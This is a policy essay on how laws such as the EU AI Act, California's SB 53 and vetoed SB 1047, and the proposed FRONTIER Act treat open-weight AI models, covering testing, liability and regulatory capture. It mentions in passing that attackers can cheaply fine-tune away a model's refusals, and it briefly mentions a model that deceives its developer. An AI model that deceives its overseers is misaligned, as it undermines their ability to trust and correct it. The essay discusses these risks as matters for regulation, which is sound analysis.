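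Some partial substitutes exist. A developer can hide a mark in the weights to help identify copies, look for dangerous versions on public sites, and share warnings with other developers. Hosting sites can check who is downloading what. These measures mostly catch people who aren't trying hard to avoid detection. People who upload an altered model also often leave out the developer's original restrictions on its use.

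Whether an open developer can comply therefore depends heavily on how a duty is worded. Testing whether fine-tuning makes a model dangerous is demanding but possible. Requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy amounts to a ban on open weights, which is why the final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 limited its shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

Incident reporting can be easier for open developers. If the law requires developers to report an incident within some number of days of learning about it, a company that can't see how people use its model will learn of few incidents and report few. It will comply with the law without making the public much safer.

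### The laws already enacted

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules for the most capable models. The main federal proposal in the United States is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). The table below includes all of these except the Illinois law. "Operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs during training, and their number is a rough measure of a model's size and cost.

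| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Highest penalty | Start | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; above the limit also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Free licences bring an exemption from some documentation, but not above the limit |
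| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No exemption |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | No exemption |
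| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations; more duties as revenue and spending rise | A report on each new model and incident reports within 72 hours; larger developers also need a framework and audits | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not yet law | No exemption; publishing weights can require a new report |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes that the federal bill would override.

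The EU exemption helps small open models more than the ones in this dispute. A university that publishes a small model under a free licence can skip the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires, but still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it was already over the limit in 2024. Moonshot would have trouble claiming the exemption for Kimi K3.1 Pro whatever its size, because the model's licence has commercial restrictions.

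Open developers whose models are above the limit have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, just as closed developers do. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or recall a model. Anthropic could fully comply with a recall order, but an open developer could only take down its own copy and ask others to do the same.

The lack of an exemption for open models in the American laws is less harsh than it sounds. California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to explain what they do about catastrophic risks and then to do what they said. An open developer that doesn't monitor users after release could probably comply by saying so, and it doesn't need the state's approval to release a model. SB 53 is therefore probably a smaller threat to open AI than a licensing system would be, but it is also unlikely to stop the release of a dangerous model.

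Revenue thresholds also leave a gap, because a developer with revenue of $400 million is exempt from most of the California duties however capable its model is. The exemption helps many start-ups, but it also covers any small company that manages to train a dangerous model cheaply.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger draft that Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June 2026. Under the draft, most duties applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill that they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party, as recorded in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), instead looks at both revenue and spending over three years:

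- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It has to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It has to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework.
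- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It also has to hire a government-licensed organisation that judges, at least every six months, whether its precautions are good enough.

This scheme licenses inspectors, and developers do not have to apply for permission to release a model. The inspector judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An open developer could therefore count its model's benefits to hospitals and researchers. But nobody has reliable numbers for those benefits or for the chance of a catastrophe.

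A company covered by the bill might sell a model through an API and decide six months later to publish the weights. The bill's text in the U.S. House of Representatives gives releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, the company has to publish a new report "before, or concurrently with" the release. A same-day report is fine for an API, because the company can still fix whatever readers find, but with open weights readers would discover a problem too late for anyone to do anything about it. Requiring the report a month earlier would put little burden on an open developer and make the report far more useful.

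If an inspector concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew it. The order also covers fine-tuned versions and binds anyone who knowingly works with the developer to evade it. It could stop a planned release but could do little about copies that other people have already downloaded.

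The bill deals fairly well with the problem of small additions that accumulate. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people could already find in much the same form outside AI models. A developer therefore can't excuse what its model reveals by pointing to an earlier open model that reveals the same thing. The rule is less clear for help with building a weapon, which counts only if it is "not publicly available", because a lawyer could argue that help from a free model is available to the public.

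The computing threshold is a bigger weakness. The bill lets officials raise it but not lower it. If developers learn to train a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to change the law before the model's developer had any duties. Cheap, efficient models are also the ones that most people can run at home.

Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that, by 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. If no version passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will have to be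 reintroduced.

### Tests that depend on what a model can do

The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming because OpenAI had trained it to work through problems at length. Its training almost certainly used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The operations are also hard to count. A company might restart a failed training run, or have one model write the training text for another, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the extra computing counts.

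Amodei's request for tests of all sufficiently capable models avoids some of this. To find out whether a model can break into a hospital's network, a regulator can have testers use the model to attack a copy of one. The test doesn't depend on the company's size or on whether it plans to publish the weights.

But somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is capable enough to need testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous result brings a company under the law, companies will have a reason not to test for danger. A regulator could avoid this by requiring a short standard test from everyone above a low limit on spending or computing power, which are easier to measure than capability. Those whose models do well would then have to run a longer test.

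The regulator would also have to decide which version of the model to test. Tse and colleagues recommend testing an open model with the kinds of changes a capable attacker could make, and giving testers the weights so that they can try to make them. OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss before publishing it. Refusing a harmful request is better evidence of safety for a closed model than for an open one, though testers still have to try to trick the closed model.

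This makes the open developer's test slower and more expensive. Tse and colleagues say testers should consider fine-tuning, compression, merging with other models and several other alterations. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after a significant change, such as when a model gains new tools or moves from an API to open weights. A model that can't write a working attack under any of these conditions should simply pass.

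### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies rather than individual models. For example, any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research might have to disclose new capabilities regularly, protect its research secrets and screen employees who could sabotage it. The law wouldn't have to settle whether an updated model counts as a new one, because these duties would apply to the company. American law already treats many banks and insurers this way, whose products also change too fast for regulators to approve each one.

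The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this idea, but its coverage still starts with a model above a certain size. A supporter quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says that tying coverage to research spending will spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". It would also spare many open developers and leave most of the compliance work to the largest closed labs. Of the main proposals, this is probably the most favourable to open models on competition.

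It is less convincing on safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that no model is safe in itself, because safety depends on the systems around it and on continuous monitoring, and that the largest developers will probably control the most widely used systems. That is a good reason to regulate OpenAI, but the developer of an open model controls hardly any of those systems. A regulator could inspect that developer every week and still not learn what a criminal in another country was doing with the weights.

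A company can also spend less than $1 billion and still produce a dangerous model, particularly if it trains the model on the outputs of a rival's. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating large developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They say governments might then consider strict rules on who may own or use powerful models, but that such rules would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They would rather strengthen hospitals, power stations and other likely targets, and admit they have no very good answer beyond that.

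Their proposal is less complete now than when they published it in July 2025, because GLM-5.3 has since shown that an open model some months behind the leaders can carry out complex attacks. Regulating large companies is still a good way to deal with problems inside them, such as poor security or a model that deceives its developer. A government worried about published weights would also need a test of the model.

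### Staged release and the framework from Z.ai

Staged release means giving access to a few people first and to more later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through an API, and then the company published the weights.

The API stage lets a developer see how people misuse the model and whether the safeguards hold. But someone who plans to remove those safeguards can wait for the download and has no reason to start earlier, while Z.ai can watch. The developer therefore learns more about casual misuse than about the attackers who would gain most from open weights.

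Z.ai held back the weights for only about two weeks, which also gave outside testers little time. CAISI and Anthropic published their assessments of GLM-5.3 in September, after the weights were out. Z.ai's own partners may have given it earlier feedback, but these findings came too late to change the release. A stage is useful if someone can say in advance which results would stop the next one. Otherwise, a developer can complete every stage and still release a dangerous model.

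Z.ai and Concordia's framework supplies part of what was missing. It sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, including from altered copies | Publish the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, or restrict access |
| Red | The model crosses a line such as a serious biological or hacking danger | Suspend the release |

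The paper argues that an open model should enter a more restrictive zone at a lower level of released capability than a closed one, because the developer can't control who uses it. Z.ai is known for publishing weights, so this is a real concession. It is also good evidence that companies competing with open models aren't the only ones arguing for stricter limits on them.

The concession has less practical effect than it appears to, because the developer decides which zone its model belongs in. Under the framework, this is a "holistic judgment" of the model's abilities, the likely attackers, the conditions of use and society's defences, so two honest people could disagree about GLM-5.3. The recommended scrutiny also depends on how close a model is to the closed frontier, with the strictest tests for models that exceed it. GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, and the framework has no numerical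 threshold that Z.ai could use to decide whether that is close to the frontier or well below it.

Tse and colleagues write that the same model might be acceptable for a well-prepared society but not for a poorly prepared one. However, Z.ai can't publish weights only for well-prepared societies. If the danger is to local hospitals, the standard should arguably depend on the hospitals with the weakest defences that an attacker could reach, which would make it much stricter than most developers would like.

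Still, the framework is more useful than a general promise to be responsible. A regulator could attach numbers to its three zones and give someone other than the developer the power to decide. Voluntary frameworks have often come before laws in other industries, and an open developer helped write this one, which is an advantage.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The proposals described so far would all delay or stop some releases. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead proposes giving closed labs a reason to publish more. American labs have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. Under the proposal, only labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule would get this protection. Each model would have to pass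 an independent risk test before release.

Labs normally publish open models when it suits them, so a start-up that builds on one can't be sure of getting another. A release schedule would let the start-up plan. It would also give the United States more open models to compete with Chinese ones. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models made up 36.5 per cent.

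The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would work: they must be good enough to compete with China's, safe enough to publish, and not so good that rivals can use them to copy the lab's best work. Open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking, so a year-old model from an American lab would hardly interest anyone looking for software flaws, while a three-month-old one might be more dangerous than GLM-5.3.

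Labs would have more room in other subjects. A lab could publish a model that was excellent at translation or medical records but weak at hacking, if it could separate those skills. Moonshot largely failed to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Under this schedule, a lab whose model fails the test would miss its release date and might lose its antitrust protection, so the lab and its friends in government would want the model to pass. The rule should therefore not penalise a lab whose model fails, perhaps letting it publish a weaker one instead. The labs would also have little reason to accept the bargain if existing law already lets them cooperate without much legal risk.

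### Whether equal tests are fair

Suppose a regulator estimates how many people a year a model would enable to carry out a serious attack, and sets the limit at 20. Without safeguards, a certain model would enable 100. If the developer sells access through an API, its filters and monitoring cut that to 10. If the developer publishes the model, the number is 90, because most attackers can remove the refusals. The same model would therefore pass if closed and fail if open.

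The regulator is measuring a real difference in harm, though an open developer can complain that this is unequal. The regulator could treat the two alike by testing both without safeguards, but then both would fail with 100. That would penalise the closed developer even though its safeguards work, and it wouldn't make the open version any safer.

The test is biased towards closed labs if the regulator takes their security on trust. Someone might steal the weights and publish them, in which case the closed model would also help 90 people. If there is a one-in-eight chance of this each year, the expected figure rises from 10 to 20, and the closed model barely passes. The regulator should also give less credit for monitoring that works poorly, as in OpenAI's slow response to the attack on Hugging Face.

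The test should also count defenders, or it will be too strict with open models that do a lot for defence. If companies used their own copies of the open model to prevent 75 attacks, the net figure for the open version would fall from 90 to 15, and it would pass. A benefit that large is quite possible for some hacking tools but very unlikely for a model that helps people make a pathogen.

The rules could also be biased against open models by counting the same danger twice. Tse and colleagues want to test open models after deliberate attempts to make them dangerous, and also to apply a lower threshold to them. If testers measure the model as released, a lower threshold makes sense, because an attacker can bring out abilities that the released version hides. But if testers have already removed the safeguards before measuring, lowering the threshold for the same reason would penalise the developer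 twice. Some reduction might still be right, since nobody can monitor or withdraw an open model after release, but the regulator should be able to say which danger each adjustment addresses.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) opposes any adjustment when the evidence is weak. The essay accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an identical closed one, but argues that vague rules hurt open developers more, because a company with full control of its model can always promise more precautions. If every uncertain case goes against openness, the best models will stay behind paywalls, and workers and public agencies will have to rent them from a few companies. The essay concludes that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is strong evidence of a danger that cheaper measures can't reduce.

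The essay is out of date on hacking. In August 2025 it could say that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but AISI has since recorded large jumps in ability, and GLM-5.3 has come out. Its general argument holds up better, especially for the many models that are far from dangerous. It also accepts more regulation than its title suggests, since it would let governments require outside tests before release and a written explanation of the decision to publish.

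The weak point is requiring confidence in the danger before delaying a release. A developer can still publish a model after a delay but can't undo publication, so even an uncertain danger can justify a short wait. Suppose publishing a model would be worth $200 million a month to its users but might contribute to a disaster costing $100 billion. A three-month delay for testing would cost $600 million, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points, even if no one is confident that the disaster would otherwise happen. A two-year delay would cost $4.8 billion and have to lower the chance by more than 4.8 points, which is much harder to justify.

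This supports short delays for models that do well on dangerous tasks and no delay for the rest. It also suggests that the regulator should have to act when the time runs out. If the developer has to prove that its model is safe before publishing it, the delay could easily become permanent, as AI Frontiers fears. A law could instead let the delay lapse unless the regulator shows a specific danger, much as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act lapse unless the Secretary of Commerce makes a new finding. The regulator would still have to finish its tests on time, and governments would have to pay for the staff and computing power.

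## Would liability for catastrophic harm stop open releases?

Under a liability rule, a developer can release a model without approval but has to pay if it later causes harm. Unlike testing before release, this does not depend on a regulator finding the danger in time. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to test carefully, and to keep the model private if the likely damages exceed the likely gain. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, relied partly on the threat of liability. Opponents said it would end large open models, and the governor vetoed it a month later.

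### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible person would have taken in its position. One common test is whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Negligence already applies to almost everyone in California. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 cited the state's Civil Code section that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

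Both rules suit a car maker fairly well, because it designed the brakes that failed and can raise the price of every car slightly to pay for lawsuits. They suit an open-weight developer less well. It may have published a model that refused to help criminals, and a stranger may then have removed the refusals and passed the model on. The developer also earns nothing from most copies, so it can't pay for lawsuits by charging a little more for each one.

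A developer sued over harm done with an altered version of its open model couldn't easily claim to be surprised by the alteration. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that someone could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Causation is harder to settle, because the court may ask whether the attacker would have succeeded anyway. If two companies publish equally capable models, each can argue that the attacker would otherwise have used the other's, and the victim may get nothing from either.

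### A closed and an open developer

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and each model has a million users who gain $100 a year from it. One developer sells access for $60 a year, and the other publishes the weights and earns nothing. Either model could contribute to a disaster costing $10 billion, but the closed developer can monitor its users, so the risk from its model is lower.

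| Per year | Closed developer | Open developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to users | $100 million | $100 million |
| Revenue | $60 million | $0 |
| Chance of the disaster | 0.1 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $50 million |
| Developer's balance under strict liability | +$50 million | −$50 million |
| Value to users minus expected harm | +$90 million | +$50 million |

Under strict liability the closed developer would carry on, perhaps after raising its price by $10. The open developer would expect to lose $50 million a year, so it would probably keep the weights private, even though publishing them would do more good than harm. If the chance of disaster were 2 per cent, the expected harm would be $200 million and keeping the weights private would be the right decision. But the developer would decide the same way in both cases, because it receives none of the $100 million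 that users gain.

Suppose the open developer could cut the risk to 0.3 per cent by spending $5 million a year on precautions, such as testing altered copies. These would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so a court would probably expect the developer to take them. Under negligence, a developer that did so would owe nothing if the disaster happened anyway. Publishing would cost it $5 million, compared with $35 million under strict liability. A company that wanted to attract engineers or weaken a rival might well pay $5 million. The victims would bear the remaining $30 million of expected harm, with no compensation from the developer.

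The court might also ask whether publishing the weights was itself careless. The release looks reasonable if the court weighs the $100 million that users gain against the $30 million of expected harm, but it may look reckless if the court considers only the danger and what closed developers do to reduce it.

Neither rule does much to deter a developer that couldn't pay the damages. A start-up with $100 million can't lose more than that, so a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster gives it an expected loss of at most $500,000. Liability would deter Meta far more than a start-up with the same model.

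### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used less than half that many operations, so the bill wouldn't have covered it. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold.

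The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent this. The bill barred the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 it would have required developers to have a yearly audit by an outside firm.

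The state's attorney general would have enforced these duties. A violation that caused injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, could have brought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. A court could also have awarded damages, and victims could still have sued under existing law.

Legislators had weakened the bill by then. They replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with one for "reasonable care", and dropped a requirement that developers sign statements to the state under penalty of perjury. At Anthropic's request, they also limited penalties before any harm occurred. The final text restricts fines until a critical harm has happened or is imminent, but seems to let the attorney general ask a court at any time to order a developer to comply. Brookings describes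 the amendment more broadly, as preventing the attorney general from suing at all before a critical harm was at least imminent.

### Who answers for an altered model

Brookings correctly noted that the May 2024 version of SB 1047 let a company alter someone else's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it. Under the final bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the accompanying duties. According to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, someone who spent less than $10 million had no obligations under the bill.

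The original developer therefore had to consider what other people might do cheaply with its model. Its safety protocol had to explain how the developer tested for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. This division of responsibility was sensible, because the original developer can test for such modifications before release and a hobbyist couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

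The bill's definition of derivatives was poorly drafted. The bill extended many duties to a "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies and copies altered without fine-tuning, but read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If an attacker spent $2.50 on fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals, the resulting copy would have fallen outside the definition. The supporters' summary and the law firm Pillsbury, however, both treated modified or fine-tuned copies as derivatives in general.

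A court might have avoided the problem by focusing on the original release, because the developer also had to take care that the covered model itself didn't materially enable a critical harm. But a company deciding whether to publish weights would have wanted a clearer answer about the most likely kind of misuse.

The bill dealt better with information that was already public. Like the FRONTIER Act, it excused a developer only if people could reasonably find the information outside other covered models. For other kinds of help, developers might still have argued that attackers could have used another developer's model instead, because supporters said in their summary that they expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the developer's release.

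### The shutdown duty and misuse by strangers

In August 2024, Li objected in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could delete. Democrats on the U.S. House Science Committee similarly thought no entrepreneur would build a product around a system whose developer "could pull the plug at any time".

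The final text doesn't support this. A "full shutdown" covered training and the copies "controlled by a developer", which excludes a copy on a university's own machines. Li's claim had some basis when she wrote, because an amendment of 20 June had limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control, but the same definition still mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. Legislators fixed this in the last round of amendments. Under a related duty that remained, companies renting out enough computing power to train a covered model had to be able to cut off those customers, but this would have affected only a handful of very large customers.

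Li also wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable whenever someone misused its model. According to Reason, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House committee, made the same claim and predicted that developers would stop releasing open models in response. They were right that a stranger's crime could lead to a case against the original developer. But the attorney general would have had to show that the developer broke one of its duties, such as taking reasonable care, and only critical harms counted. The bill didn't require developers to "predict every possible use", in Li's words.

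Bengio (2024) answered Li nine days later in Fortune with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had helped to arrange the article. Bengio pointed out that the shutdown exception was there so that open developers could comply, but said that complying would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. So he and Li agreed that the bill would make some releases harder. He thought this was justified for dangerous models, because nobody can take them back once they are released.

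### Small developers and the word "reasonable"

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers. In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) argued that the bill would burden start-ups. It said many of them had raised well over $100 million to train models. But the bill's threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, so a start-up could raise $300 million without ever reaching it.

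The firm also greatly overstated how many companies the bill would affect. It said that at least three existing models exceeded the limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and expected the number to triple within a year. But that limit applied to the computing used to fine-tune a covered model, and the firm had compared it with the total used to train models such as Llama 3.1 from scratch.

The firm's argument about existing law was better. Bengio's side said that developers already had to take reasonable care, so the bill added little. The firm replied that most software comes with a contract, and that California courts often don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract covers them. This would matter to a business that lost money because its model failed, but less in a catastrophe, where the victims may be injured and probably have no contract with the developer. Still,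 the firm was right that audits, published protocols and fines of 10 per cent were new.

In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), Ng worried about prison for perjury and about a small, unelected Frontier Model Division that could charge fees and that large companies could lobby. Legislators removed the perjury provision and replaced the division with a nine-member board. One seat was for the open-source community, and members could not have financial interests in the companies the board oversaw. Companies would still have had a reason to lobby the board, because it would have approved the binding rules on audits and thresholds.

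His objection to the word "reasonable" applies to the final text too. He wrote that a developer might take precautions it honestly considers adequate, and that a jury with the benefit of hindsight might disagree years later. Meta complained of having to meet "standards that don’t exist" and of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Brookings answers that courts have centuries of experience with reasonable care. That experience does not extend to publishing a model that strangers can retrain.

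The bill listed four things for a court to consider, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers of "comparably powerful models". In 2024 most such developers were closed labs that could monitor their users, so an open developer might have done badly in the comparison. The list didn't include the benefits of a release to hospitals, researchers or anyone else. It wasn't exhaustive, and a court might have weighed benefits when deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable", but an open developer couldn't have relied on that.

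Fortune (2024) listed LeCun, Ng and Li among opponents who wanted the state to regulate how people use models, not the models themselves. The bill's final text did regulate models, since its duties depended on how much computing went into a model. Regulating uses works well for a bank that screens loan applications with AI, because inspectors can find the bank. It doesn't help much with someone who downloads a model to attack a power station, and the developer may be the last identifiable company to have had the model before the attacker.

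### What the supporters claimed

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (7 August 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". It said the bill had no licensing system and no strict liability, which was also true of the final text. A developer could have released any model without permission. But if a court later found the risk unreasonable, the release would have been illegal, so an anxious developer might have treated the rule much like a licensing requirement under which it had to approve its own releases.

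The professors argued that the bill was light because it relied on companies' own risk assessments. Bengio's Fortune article presented the bill as a way to stop companies from grading their own homework. These claims are hard to reconcile. The outside auditor would have checked whether a company complied with the bill, but the company would still have made the first judgement about danger.

In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, law professor Mark Lemley thought the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but that complying would still be a significant burden. He wasn't sure the benefits were worth the costs.

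The final bill would probably have stopped few releases at first, because few models were large enough to be covered and it based liability on carelessness. It would have had more effect as open models became dangerous. If a large developer had published a model that could break into browsers by itself, knowing that anyone could remove its refusals, a jury might well have found that unreasonable. Supporters would have considered this a success. The worst outcome for openness would have been a developer keeping a somewhat less dangerous model private because it couldn't predict a jury's verdict.

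### OpenAI, Anthropic and the veto

OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then concluded that the bill was good on balance, according to the sponsors' statement *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, 2024). Some employees of the leading labs publicly disagreed with their employers. In a joint statement, they said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their strongest models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

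An investor at Andreessen Horowitz called California's SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture" in the firm's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* replied that no large technology company had publicly supported it. Those companies therefore probably did not design the bill to protect themselves, though companies can still benefit from a law they opposed.

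Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

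The point about small models has held up fairly well. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, which opposed the bill, had made the related point that computing gets cheaper, so a competitor might train a similar model six months later and fall below the threshold. But a law that misses some dangerous models can still be useful for the ones it covers, and Newsom could have asked for a lower threshold.

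Newsom's point about settings is weaker for catastrophic misuse. Someone could use a model to design a pathogen at home instead of in a hospital or a bank, and the publisher of open weights can't know in advance where the model will be used. Newsom's veto message never mentions open-source AI. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also seemed to want a test based on danger instead of size, which could cover smaller open models that SB 1047 would not have covered.

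### After the veto

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the computing threshold, the duties to publish and report, and the protection for whistleblowers. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the shutdown duty and the yearly audits. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047's limit would have started at about $10 million. SB 53 doesn't require an open developer to pay victims if its precautions fail. Victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law and persuade a court that publishing the weights was careless.

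In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules, mandatory incident reports and government power to halt dangerous deployments, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress or a state could make liability rules easier on open developers in several ways, each with a drawback.

The law could require developers to carry insurance. This would help if a start-up couldn't pay for a disaster, and it would give the insurer a reason to inspect the model before release. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a price. Under strict liability, the careful open developer in the example would have to pay at least $30 million a year for full cover, which would stop the release just as the liability itself would. Under negligence, the premium could be much lower, since the insurer would pay only if the developer had been careless.

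A second possibility is a safe harbour, which protects developers from lawsuits if they follow specified steps. A developer might have to let outsiders fine-tune the model to try to make it dangerous, publish the results, and withhold the weights if the model failed. In return, it wouldn't be liable for what others later did with the model. This would give Ng's developers the certainty they lacked under SB 1047. However, developers would have little reason to do more than the specified steps, and attackers will find methods the required tests didn't cover.

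Both leave the open developer paying for precautions while its users get most of the benefit. A government that thinks a release is worth $100 million a year to the public could instead compensate victims from taxes, provided the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could then afford to publish, but taxpayers would be insuring a risk that nobody knows how to price.

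## Why might restrictions favour established firms?

Tests, audits and insurance cost money, and a company with billions in revenue can pay for them more easily than a start-up can. *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, from the business school IESE, reaches the same conclusion as Ng and LeCun. It argues that, whatever the merits of the safety worries, licences for advanced models would put up barriers to start-ups and hurt anyone who wants to share models freely. Such rules are therefore "hard to distinguish from maximal value capture by the incumbents".

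Economists have made versions of the argument that restrictions favour established firms since 1971, mostly about oil, lorries and alcohol. Their versions are more careful than the slogan and help to identify which rules would protect incumbents.

### What an industry wants from the state

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation that applies to them, and that it works "primarily for [their] benefit". An industry can ask the state for cash, control over who enters its market, rules that hold back substitutes, or fixed prices.

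Cash subsidies are less useful to established firms than they seem, because they attract newcomers who want a share. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. By the same logic, a leading AI lab should prefer a licensing rule to a subsidy for computing power, since the subsidy would also help fund new competitors.

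Stigler thought an informed public would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct vote. But people can't vote on every such question, so they elect representatives with wide discretion. Refiners then follow oil quotas closely, but few voters do.

His most useful example for AI concerns trucks, which were taking business from the railways. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and protecting the roads was an obvious public reason. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. A truck does the same damage to a road whichever stations it serves, so only the railways' interests explain the difference. One can examine an AI rule the same way, by asking whether the danger explains each distinction it draws. It makes sense to test an open model with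 its refusals removed, because criminals can remove them, but a registration fee for open models alone would be much harder to explain.

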